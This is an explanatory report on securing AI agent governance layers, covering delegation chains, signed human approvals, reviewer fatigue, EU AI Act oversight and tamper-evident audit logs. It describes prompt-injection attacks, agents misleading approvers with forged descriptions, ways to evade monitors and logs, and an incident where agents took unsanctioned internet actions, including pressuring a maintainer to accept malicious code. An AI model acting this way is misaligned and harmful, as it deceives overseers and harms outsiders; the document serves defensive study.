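The malicious LiteLLM releases stole secrets, and the maintainers' statement doesn't mention any altered decisions. But an attacker with code inside an enforcement point could make it approve one forbidden email without changing the signed policy. An auditor can detect this by re-running the recorded decisions on a second copy of the decision software, on a machine the layer's administrators don't control.

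*LEANGUARD* replayed the τ²-bench runs and reproduced all 7,720 decisions, and Tallam reports having enough evidence to reconstruct decisions in every trial. Neither test involved a compromised decision point, so they show that the method is workable but not how well it catches an attacker. Microsoft's draft falls slightly short of what an auditor would need, because it requires each record to include the policy's name and the facts at the time but does not require the policy's version or fingerprint. The auditor would have to use other records to find out which text was in force when the agent sent the email.

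Both copies will agree on a wrong answer if the policy is too broad or the recorded facts are false. They will also agree if they come from the same compromised release. A firm could use a different implementation for the second copy. Microsoft's draft makes this possible in principle by requiring versions in five programming languages to follow one specification. A guard model's verdicts are harder to audit this way because they can vary between runs.

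An audit the next morning is too late to stop an email from being sent. Rule decisions take microseconds, so the firm could run both copies before a serious action and send the contract only if their decisions match.

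## Forged identities and excessive delegated authority

Re-running a decision doesn't help if the record of who made the request is wrong. The firm lets its agent email counsel only on behalf of staff who work on the case, so the layer has to identify the person each tool call is made for. This becomes difficult once agents delegate to other agents. For example, an employee asks a planning agent to handle a matter, the planner hands part of it to an executor agent, and the executor calls the mail tool.

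*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties into five layers: the user, the deploying organisation, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Authority passes down from the user, but tools also send text back up, and some of it comes from strangers, such as the messages in an inbox. The paper therefore separates the record of where text came from, which labels like those in FIDES provide, from the record of who passed authority to whom.

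### The confused deputy

An agent that takes work from other agents can easily become a confused deputy, using its own authority for somebody who lacks it. In the original example, a compiler could write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no right to change those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it, so the user did not need to forge a credential or break into anything.

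*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for when an agent acts as a confused deputy. Let R be the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs. The condition holds when the agent opens a resource for a user and (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it looks up the answer.

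Chains of agents create more opportunities to forge identities and exploit excessive authority. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an attack in which a compromised agent with few permissions sends a forged message to an agent with more permissions, which acts on it without verifying the sender's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches another agent to take the forbidden action. It also notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

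A layer that checks only the last caller misses these attacks. It confirms that the executor is genuine and may send email, then allows the email. According to Tallam, existing policy engines typically make this mistake by reducing the chain to its most recent member. Checking only the employee's permissions is no better, because the executor could then do anything the employee can, including work unrelated to the task.

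### Authority as an intersection

Tallam's alternative is a composite principal, which treats the whole chain as the acting party. Each link records a party, the permissions it held when it delegated, the time, and how long the delegation lasts. The layer removes expired permissions and takes the intersection of the rest:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

K₀ is the user's set of permissions and Kₙ is the set of the agent that makes the call.

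Suppose folders A and B belong to different clients, and the employee works for both. The executor is a mail agent that serves the whole firm.

| Party | Read A | Read B | Send inside the firm | Send outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Executor | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Whole chain | yes | no | yes | no |

The chain may only read A and send email inside the firm. It can't send email outside because the planner lacks that permission, even though the employee and the executor both have it. A check on the executor alone would have allowed an outside email. If the planner's permission to read A expires at five o'clock, then after that the chain can only send email inside the firm.

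Tallam also enforces attenuation at each delegation, so the permissions passed on must be a subset of the delegator's own (Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ). The planner therefore could not have given the executor permission to send outside, and a delegated permission cannot outlast the delegator's. The intersection matters when agents also have standing permissions of their own, as the mail agent does here. If every permission came through such delegations, the last set would already be the smallest, and the intersection would add nothing.

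The drawback of attenuation is that an agent in the middle of the chain must hold every permission that the agents below it need. The planner would need permission to send email outside the firm before the executor could email outside counsel, even if the planner never sends anything itself. The firm can avoid this by having the employee delegate the email directly to the executor.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests attenuation on tasks much like the firm's. In one, an agent summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a worker agent, which may return text only to the user. A planted clause tells the worker to send the contract's restrictions to an outside address. The monitor blocks this, and would also stop the worker from creating a sub-agent with access to that address. Two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of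 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every proposal. The researchers acknowledge that any correct monitor would do the same, because each attack required something outside the grant.

### Forgery, theft and replay

The intersection is only as reliable as the evidence for each link. In Tallam's design, each delegating party signs the link it creates, including the permissions and the expiry time. An attacker would have to forge that party's signature to alter the link.

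Signing a credential doesn't prevent its theft, and many agents use bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked for eight controls, including attenuation, short lifetimes and revocation, in the default settings of common agent software. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, had none of them. MCP's authorization rules provide short-lived credentials that work only at a named server, but no attenuation between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification. They work for a company that sells such controls, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

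Their own design uses a broker, a trusted service that issues a new credential at each delegation. Each credential is narrower than the last, expires quickly, and works only for the program that received it. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged credentials in a random test. A stolen credential still worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity, so that identity needs protection too.

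In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential. The gap is this large because the simulation's shared credential allowed every action and its delegated tasks were tiny. But the advantage is real, since with the broker the possible damage depends on the size of the task rather than the size of the firm.

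### Tying each tool call to a person

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) describes a gateway that makes authorization decisions on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it cannot read or change the policy.

The gateway accepts a user's message only with a signature made from that user's secret key. The signature covers:

- the user's identity
- the session
- a fingerprint of the message
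- a random number that works only once
- the time

By default, a message's timestamp must be within 300 seconds of the gateway's clock. Someone who captures a message cannot replay it, because the gateway has already received its random number. The first valid message ties the session to its sender, and every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest valid message. The gateway then checks the user's role, the call's arguments and the user's rate limit for that tool. Text in a document saying that a partner approved a payment doesn't change whose session it is.

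The gateway also holds the passwords for outside services and fills them in only after it allows a call. The user's signing key needs similar protection, because the design assumes that nobody discloses the key, and an agent running on the employee's laptop may be able to read it.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight consistently refused the dangerous action in 38% to 100% of them, depending on the model. No dangerous call got past the gateway, but this was guaranteed by the test's design, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the caller was not an owner.

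A more informative comparison used nine incidents from an earlier study of misbehaving agents. The full design blocked all nine, rules on arguments alone blocked four, and delegation credentials alone blocked none. The five incidents that the argument rules missed involved impersonation and tools that the owner legitimately uses. A rule that ignores the caller can only allow or block such a tool for everyone. Kodathala rebuilt the rival designs in simplified form, so the comparison measures what each component contributes rather than how well the original systems perform.

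Signed messages do little against text planted in a document that an authorised employee asks the agent to read, because the resulting action carries the employee's authority. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that served the attacker, but the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. When two agent programs kept their built-in tools, the model used those instead, bypassing the gateway.

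### Binding an identity to its tools

An agent with a genuine credential may have changed since the firm approved it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) describes an agent that is approved to write and test code and later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its old credential still works, although nobody authorised the agent to browse the web.

Zhou's certificates name the agent's model and contain a single fingerprint of its complete set of tools, calculated from each tool's name, version, code and permissions. Before granting access, the layer calculates the fingerprint again from the current tools:

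access requires H(current tools) = H(approved tools)

If anyone adds, removes or alters a tool, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set. Conversations and stored memories don't affect the fingerprint, so ordinary work doesn't trigger the check. Microsoft's draft specification fingerprints tools individually, whereas Zhou's method also catches a tool that is harmless in itself but not approved for this agent.

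The check depends on an accurate list of current tools, which the layer should get from a source the agent cannot alter. For closed-source tools, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so a supplier could change the code without the check detecting it.

Zhou evaluated 12 attack scenarios, then ran seven attacks on a working system of five agents that used Anthropic's Claude models. The strength of the evidence varies considerably:

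| Evidence | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated unit tests | Nine scenarios: an added tool, altered tool code, a substituted model, a certificate above the issuer's own level, an altered log record, a dispute over blame, pooled credentials, a forged chain, and delegation beyond the permitted depth | The code handled all nine correctly |
| Analysis after the fact | Three scenarios: poisoned source material, a planted instruction that spreads to later stages, and a phishing link in the output | Records help an investigator trace the first two, and re-running the model can reveal the link; the framework prevents none of them |
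| Live pipeline | Six of the nine unit-tested attacks, plus an agent that secretly replaced its model's output | The system detected six in real time and the replaced output by re-running the model afterwards |

Zhou acknowledges that the unit tests check whether the algorithms are correct, not whether they withstand real attackers. The live attacks are better evidence because the whole system was running, but Zhou also wrote those attacks. The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls. This suggests the software is reliable, though this check is unlikely to raise a false alarm for an agent whose tools never change.

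### Permissions broader than the task

Attenuation only shrinks the authority already granted, so it cannot correct an initial grant that was too broad. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept their monitor the same and varied the grant. None of the 45 attacks succeeded when the grant matched the task, but 30 did after they added a single outside address for "convenience". The other 15 failed because they relied on authority that the monitor had already revoked. Several other mistakes in the grant only blocked legitimate work.

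Even an exact grant cannot prevent a leak through a permitted destination that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that checks the actor, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not the content or its length. Such a monitor must treat two messages that match on all those points the same way, so if it permits a harmless message to a public page, it must also permit a matching one that contains a secret.

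The researchers' longer test, in which agents exchanged messages and could retry, had the same result in practice. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked from 38 to 9 out of 45, and all nine leaked through comments on a code-review page that outsiders could read. If the firm's agent may file extracts from a client's folder on a public court docket, something also has to check what each extract contains.

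The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a real case of excess authority in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents built on seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

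No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), an opinion piece by a designer of authorization systems, argues that containment worked and that the agents' capabilities were broader than their intended authority. AISI's account supports this reading. The same network access let an agent download a tool and post to a stranger's project, but only the download was part of the task. A list of permitted sites might not have blocked the post while allowing the download, because GitHub, where the agent posted, also hosts many tools. The rule would have to restrict what agents can do on a site as well as which sites they can reach.

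The figure of 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its scope, but agents also overstepped in runs with adequate instructions. AISI cannot yet determine to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

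### Credentials that outlive the task

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. Bhushan cites August 2026 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that favours short-lived credentials that work at only one service. But a task can end before its credentials expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after somebody stops their supervisor. A worker agent may also start a queued job after the employee has cancelled it.

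Expiry alone also leaves a gap in the composite principal, because each link records the permissions a party held when it delegated. If the employee is removed from the case, an earlier delegation remains valid until it expires, as a stored "allow" does.

Revocation closes the gap if it reaches every agent further down the chain. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' design, revoking one grant also revokes every grant derived from it, and the monitor checks the whole chain before each action. The design blocked all five attempts to act after a cancellation, while a fixed list of permitted destinations let all five through because the destinations were still on it. For long jobs, the governance layer also has to interrupt agents that are already working. If it renews their short-lived credentials automatically, it should first confirm that the task is still open, or the short lifetime will do little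 to limit their access.

The firm can revoke only credentials it controls. In the AISI exercise, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Revoking the first agent's internal credentials would not have closed those accounts. Network rules that stopped the agents from opening or using such accounts would have been more effective.

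### Trust earned through good behaviour

A firm may want to give an agent more freedom as its record improves. Zhou suggests, as future work, trust scores that change with an agent's recorded history. But an attacker who controls the agent can build up a high score with hundreds of harmless tasks, then use it to carry out one seriously harmful action.

A formula that Zhou uses for detecting substituted models also shows how little a clean record proves. If an agent passes n independent checks, the highest rate of misbehaviour p consistent with that record, at confidence 1 − α, is:

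p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

After 100 clean checks, the share of the agent's actions that are bad, p, could still be as high as 4.5% at 99% confidence. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, that rate would mean 45 bad actions a day. This bound assumes that the checks are a random sample of the agent's future work. An attacker who waits for a valuable opportunity breaks that assumption, and the clean record then sets no limit on p.

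Trust scores are safer if, like delegation, they can only reduce authority. An agent with a poor record could lose permissions or have more of its actions sent to a reviewer, but a good record would never add a permission that its delegation chain lacks. If the firm wants to give a reliable agent more authority, a person should grant it for a particular kind of task, and the new permission should expire like any other.

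## Human approvals that do not match what is carried out

The firm's policy requires a staff member to approve any email that carries a confidential contract. Suppose she reads "Send the signed contract to outside counsel" and clicks "approve". Her approval protects the client only if the email that is sent matches the description she read.

Of the 21 production agent systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), 15 ask for human approval while the agent runs. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) cite the survey in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an October study of attacks on the approval step.

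### What an approval has to achieve

Kodathala and colleagues require that a compromised agent be unable to produce the human approval, and that the approval commit to exactly the action the harness carries out.

The condition about the agent comes from two-factor login. A password and a one-time code count as two factors only if someone who steals one doesn't also get the other. If the agent asks "Shall I send it?" in a chat window and any "yes" in that window counts, anyone who controls the chat can give the approval. Moving the question to the employee's phone doesn't help much if the agent still writes the text, because she is then approving a description written by the agent she is supposed to be checking.

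The condition about the action has a precedent in European payment law. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, requires payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code is specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. Effect binding extends it to agents by tying an approval to the exact action and all its arguments. Emails need this broader binding because a change to the attachment, the text or any copied recipient can do as much damage as a change to the main address.

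### Shown, signed, executed

An approval can fail in what the reviewer sees, what her device signs, or what the harness then executes. Kodathala and colleagues built twelve attacks on these three steps.

| Where the approval fails | What could go wrong at the firm | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The screen omits a recipient, or two different emails look identical on it | Trusted code draws the screen from the tool call, and different calls always look different |
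| What the device signs | The signature doesn't cover this email, or comes from a device that no employee registered | The signature covers every argument, and only staff can register a device |
| What the harness executes | The attachment changes after the approval, or one approval sends two emails | The layer executes a stored copy of the approved call, once |

The researchers also audited ten agent runtimes, the software kits for building and running agents. By their reading, none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag, so the firm could not prove to a client that a particular employee approved a particular email.

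The researchers could measure effect binding in eight of the ten kits. In four, the action could change between approval and execution, though one of these gaps was minor. Three passed the tests, and Google's kit failed only against an attacker who could edit its stored sessions. The audit covers the approval step as the kits document it, and a careful development team can close several of the gaps. It excludes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because the researchers did not test proprietary products.

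Methods for binding an approval to a specific action are further along than methods for showing the approver what that action is. The approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest outside design in the study. It rejects any action that differs from the approved one, and it doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also bound payments correctly, but its sample approval screen could display two different payees identically.

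### An undisclosed recipient

In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. Its description of the email omits the copy but is otherwise accurate, so it matches the request exactly and even a careful reviewer has no reason to object. If trusted code instead generates a card from the tool call, the card's title lists both recipients.

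Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions, which differed only in the source of the text, to 15 current language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card.

The firm's list of permitted recipients would also stop this email if the rule checks every field that can hold an address. The card matters more for details that no list covers, such as which version of the contract the agent attached.

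### From tool call to signed approval

The study's reference defence, Agent Step-Up (ASU), is a gateway on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Kodathala's earlier gateway, aiAuthZ, tied each tool call to a person but had no way for that person to approve one specific action. ASU adds this in six steps:

1. **Standard form.** The gateway rewrites the tool call as a descriptor, Δ, which lists the tool, every argument, all recipients or other targets, the user, the session and an expiry time. It writes file paths out in full, puts email addresses in lower case and rejects any argument that the tool doesn't define. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ.
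2. **Digest.** The gateway computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the descriptor, h = H(Δ).
3. **Policy.** The gateway's rules allow the call, deny it or require an approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. **Card.** The gateway draws the approval card from Δ and serves it directly to the employee's phone. The card names every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps labels chosen by the agent apart from its own. The agent's explanation sits in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
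5. **Signature.** The phone signs c = H(h, id, n, g), where id is the reference number, n is a random number that works once, and g is the fingerprint of any standing permission the employee grants at the same time. The private key stays on the phone.
6. **Execution.** When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway refuses.

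The gateway's own work takes a few milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a person needs to read the card.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that an approval works at most once. It also proved that the gateway executes an approved action only if the person approved that exact action, under three assumptions:

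- The reviewer decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register its key.
- The approval page shows the card that belongs to the signature.

Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers dropped one of the assumptions. The assumption about the page is necessary because a phone's signing component doesn't display what it signs. A proof can't show whether reviewers decide from the card, because that depends on how people behave.

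### What binding and the card achieved

Some of the study's scripted attacks altered or reused an action after its approval. They succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session or a run, and never against ASU. The ASU result follows from its design, since the gateway has only the approved version of the action to execute.

To test the card, the researchers replayed 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. The agent described the action the user wanted while requesting the attacker's action. These forged descriptions succeeded 54% of the time without the trusted card and 3% with it. The 3% were actions that the policy allowed without human approval.

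The approver in that test was a program that compared everything on the card with the task, a better check than any person would make. A second approver program accepted the agent's text as true whenever it appeared. The attacks succeeded against this second program 54% of the time even with the card, because the card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%. The firm should probably leave the explanation off, since the employee can judge the email without it.

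Showing only the main facts, as a bank does, was a weaker defence than showing the full card. With a simulated approver that sometimes missed details, 20% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded when the screen listed only the payee and amount, and 6% succeeded when it showed the full card. The agent's descriptions were honest in both cases.

The 15 language models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. When they read the agent's description, they caught 30% of the attacks and refused none of the harmless requests. When they read the card, they caught 98% of the attacks but also refused 16% of the harmless requests. In 88 of those 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the test used in place of a real message. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%. A fuller card does give a reviewer more to object to, so the firm has to display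 messages in the form its staff expect.

The models made nearly the same decisions whether or not the card included the agent's explanation, unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent. But a language model that approves actions is a guard model, and 34 test cases are little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who searches for its mistakes.

The phone itself added no measurable benefit over showing the same card on the agent's own machine. The two versions gave the same result in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences arose because only the phone version offered standing permissions. However, no experiment let the attacker control the display on the agent's machine, and protection against that is one of the two main reasons to use a phone. The other is the signature, which an outsider can check later as audit evidence.

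A standing permission, such as "allow similar emails", means the reviewer sees fewer requests, but each approval has greater consequences. ASU fixes the recipients, accounts and file paths in such a permission and limits how often the agent may use it. Even so, standing permissions raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70% against a simulated careless approver, whose single click also approved the later uses, but lowered it from 20% to zero against a more attentive one.

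### Requests in volume

An attacker who can make an agent ask repeatedly needs only one mistake from the reviewer. If she misses each harmful request with probability q, the chance that at least one of k requests gets through is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 20%, three requests succeed about 49% of the time, and 30 requests almost always do.

Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests within a run in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure this. ASU allows one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding a simulated reviewer with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with these limits, compared with 100% without them.

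Small requests can also add up to a large one. In one test, the agent tried to make ten $50 payments, each below the amount that required approval. All ten went through when the policy only limited individual payments, but the attack failed when the policy also limited the total over a period.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that some systems carry out a request if no reviewer answers in time, which helps an attacker who waits for the weekend. It recommends treating an unanswered request as refused. The paper's list of threats is partly AI-generated and contains no measurements of this risk, but the advice only extends fail-closed behaviour to human approval.

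### How real reviewers behave

Kodathala and colleagues tested no human subjects, so their figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes. Studies of real reviewers suggest that those assumptions were generous.

In a coding study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked without knowing which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's guard model missed only 116 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught just 6 of those 116, so adding a tired reviewer after the guard would have stopped very few additional commands.

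Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers, who had no project of their own to lose, might have been more careful with their employer's data. Ordinary use is consistent with the test results, however. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. Some of those rejections presumably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans.

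In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action, such as internet access or destructive commands, without looking closely. The share was nearly the same, at 61%, among developers who review code carefully. It was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among the others (43%), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported by volunteers, who may understate their own carelessness.

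Some approval prompts give even a careful reviewer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

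*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts an agent. If a governance layer widens an agent's permissions because an employee always clicks "yes", the agent may gain those permissions because she is tired.

### Giving reviewers the right evidence

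An approval card that shows the exact arguments still leaves out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The request to send the report names the right file and auditor, but nothing in it shows that the report now contains the invoices.

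The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
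| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

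Even the best screen let nearly a quarter of harmful requests through. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that supplies the linked history, letting it block actions without a human reviewer. For one agent, the share of attacked runs in which a harmful action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. With only partial records of the agent's actions, the monitor detected far fewer of the violations that build up over several steps and blocked more legitimate work.

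This favours letting code make the decisions it can and asking people only about the rest. But reducing the number of prompts helps only if people are still asked about the actions that attacks use. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation of tired reviewers, attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the layer never requested approval, 35% when it requested approval for everything, and 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the last case used actions that no longer required approval, and the ranking of the three policies changed with how quickly reviewers were assumed to tire.

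Reviewers also need to know what they should refuse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The firm can help reviewers by printing the restriction on the card, such as "counsel may receive the signed version only".

General warnings are less useful. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that attackers had turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a visible warning suggests that somebody is keeping watch. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and gave people something they could check quickly. For example, the firm could show on the card, next to the email address, that the agent has never emailed that address before.

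The firm can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a request that they should refuse and that the layer will not carry out. If they approve most of these, the approval step isn't protecting the client, and the firm should replace it with a rule or send reviewers fewer requests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants for the firm would probably count as high-risk, but one that emails contracts to counsel probably would not.

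According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

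- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

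Article 14 is much less specific than the payment rules and doesn't require a person to approve each action. It also doesn't require a provider to tie approvals to exact arguments or protect the approval screen from the system under review. A provider could arguably infer both requirements from the word "effectively", since a reviewer who reads a compromised agent's own description isn't overseeing the agent. The provision on automation bias also looks weak, because the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about the risks were not more careful. Enough time to review, a manageable number of requests and an informative approval card would probably help more than a warning about bias, and the deployer's duty to provide support could be read to cover them.

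None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

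## Audit records that are altered, cut short or incomplete

An employee's signed approval is useful as evidence only if the firm can later produce it, along with a reliable record of what the agent sent. If a client discovers in April that a stranger received the contract in March, the audit record should let the firm establish who asked for the email, which rules allowed it, who approved it and what the agent had read beforehand. Auditors also need the record to re-run the layer's decisions. Anyone who can alter the record can hide a forbidden action or make it look approved.

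*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each record eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy's verdict, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and the chain of delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns. Separate fields make an investigation much easier. In a simulated incident, a text search of ordinary logs for one policy decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant record.

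### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes edits detectable by including each record's fingerprint in the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, record i)

Here, i is the record's number, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, stores every decision this way. To verify the log, software recomputes the fingerprints from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

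Suppose the firm's log has three records:

1. The agent reads the contract.
2. The agent emails the contract to counsel.
3. The agent emails the contract to a stranger.

| Change to the log | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Edit record 2 | The recomputed h(2) differs from the stored one |
| Edit record 2 and replace h(2) | h(2) now matches, but h(3) doesn't, because it came from the old h(2) |
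| Delete record 2 | The numbers jump from 1 to 3 |
| Delete record 3 | Nothing: h(1) and h(2) are both correct |
| Edit record 2 and recompute h(2) and h(3) | Nothing: every fingerprint matches |

Without record 3, the log is identical to the one the firm had before the agent wrote to the stranger. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on a governance layer for AI-planned genome editing, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A verifier with only the log therefore cannot tell whether somebody cut it short.

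Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by editing or deleting records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at every position except the last record. In their format, each record contains its predecessor's fingerprint but not its own, so nothing protects the newest record until another one follows.

### Attackers with more control over the log

An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute an ordinary hash chain, because the hash function is public. A keyed chain, an option Ali and colleagues support, calculates each fingerprint with a secret key, so it detects edits by someone who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the key. It doesn't detect truncation, since the remaining fingerprints are still genuine, and it doesn't stop an administrator who holds the key from recomputing the chain.

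Signatures made with a shared key are also weak evidence for outsiders. In aiAuthZ, the gateway holds the same key that the user's software uses to sign messages, so the gateway could have produced a signature itself. Kodathala acknowledges that the record proves a message's origin to the operator but not to an outsider who distrusts the operator. To convince such an outsider, the user would need to sign with a private key that the gateway doesn't have.

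To detect whether an administrator has truncated or completely rewritten the log, another party has to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of records. If the firm's outside auditor holds h(3) and the number 3, a log that ends at record 2 fails the check. When the log has grown to 500 records, the auditor can still check that record 3 has the same fingerprint. Both BioFirewall and aiAuthZ support such a check, but neither sends the fingerprint to an outside party, so a firm that only installs the software has no protection against these attacks by its own administrators.

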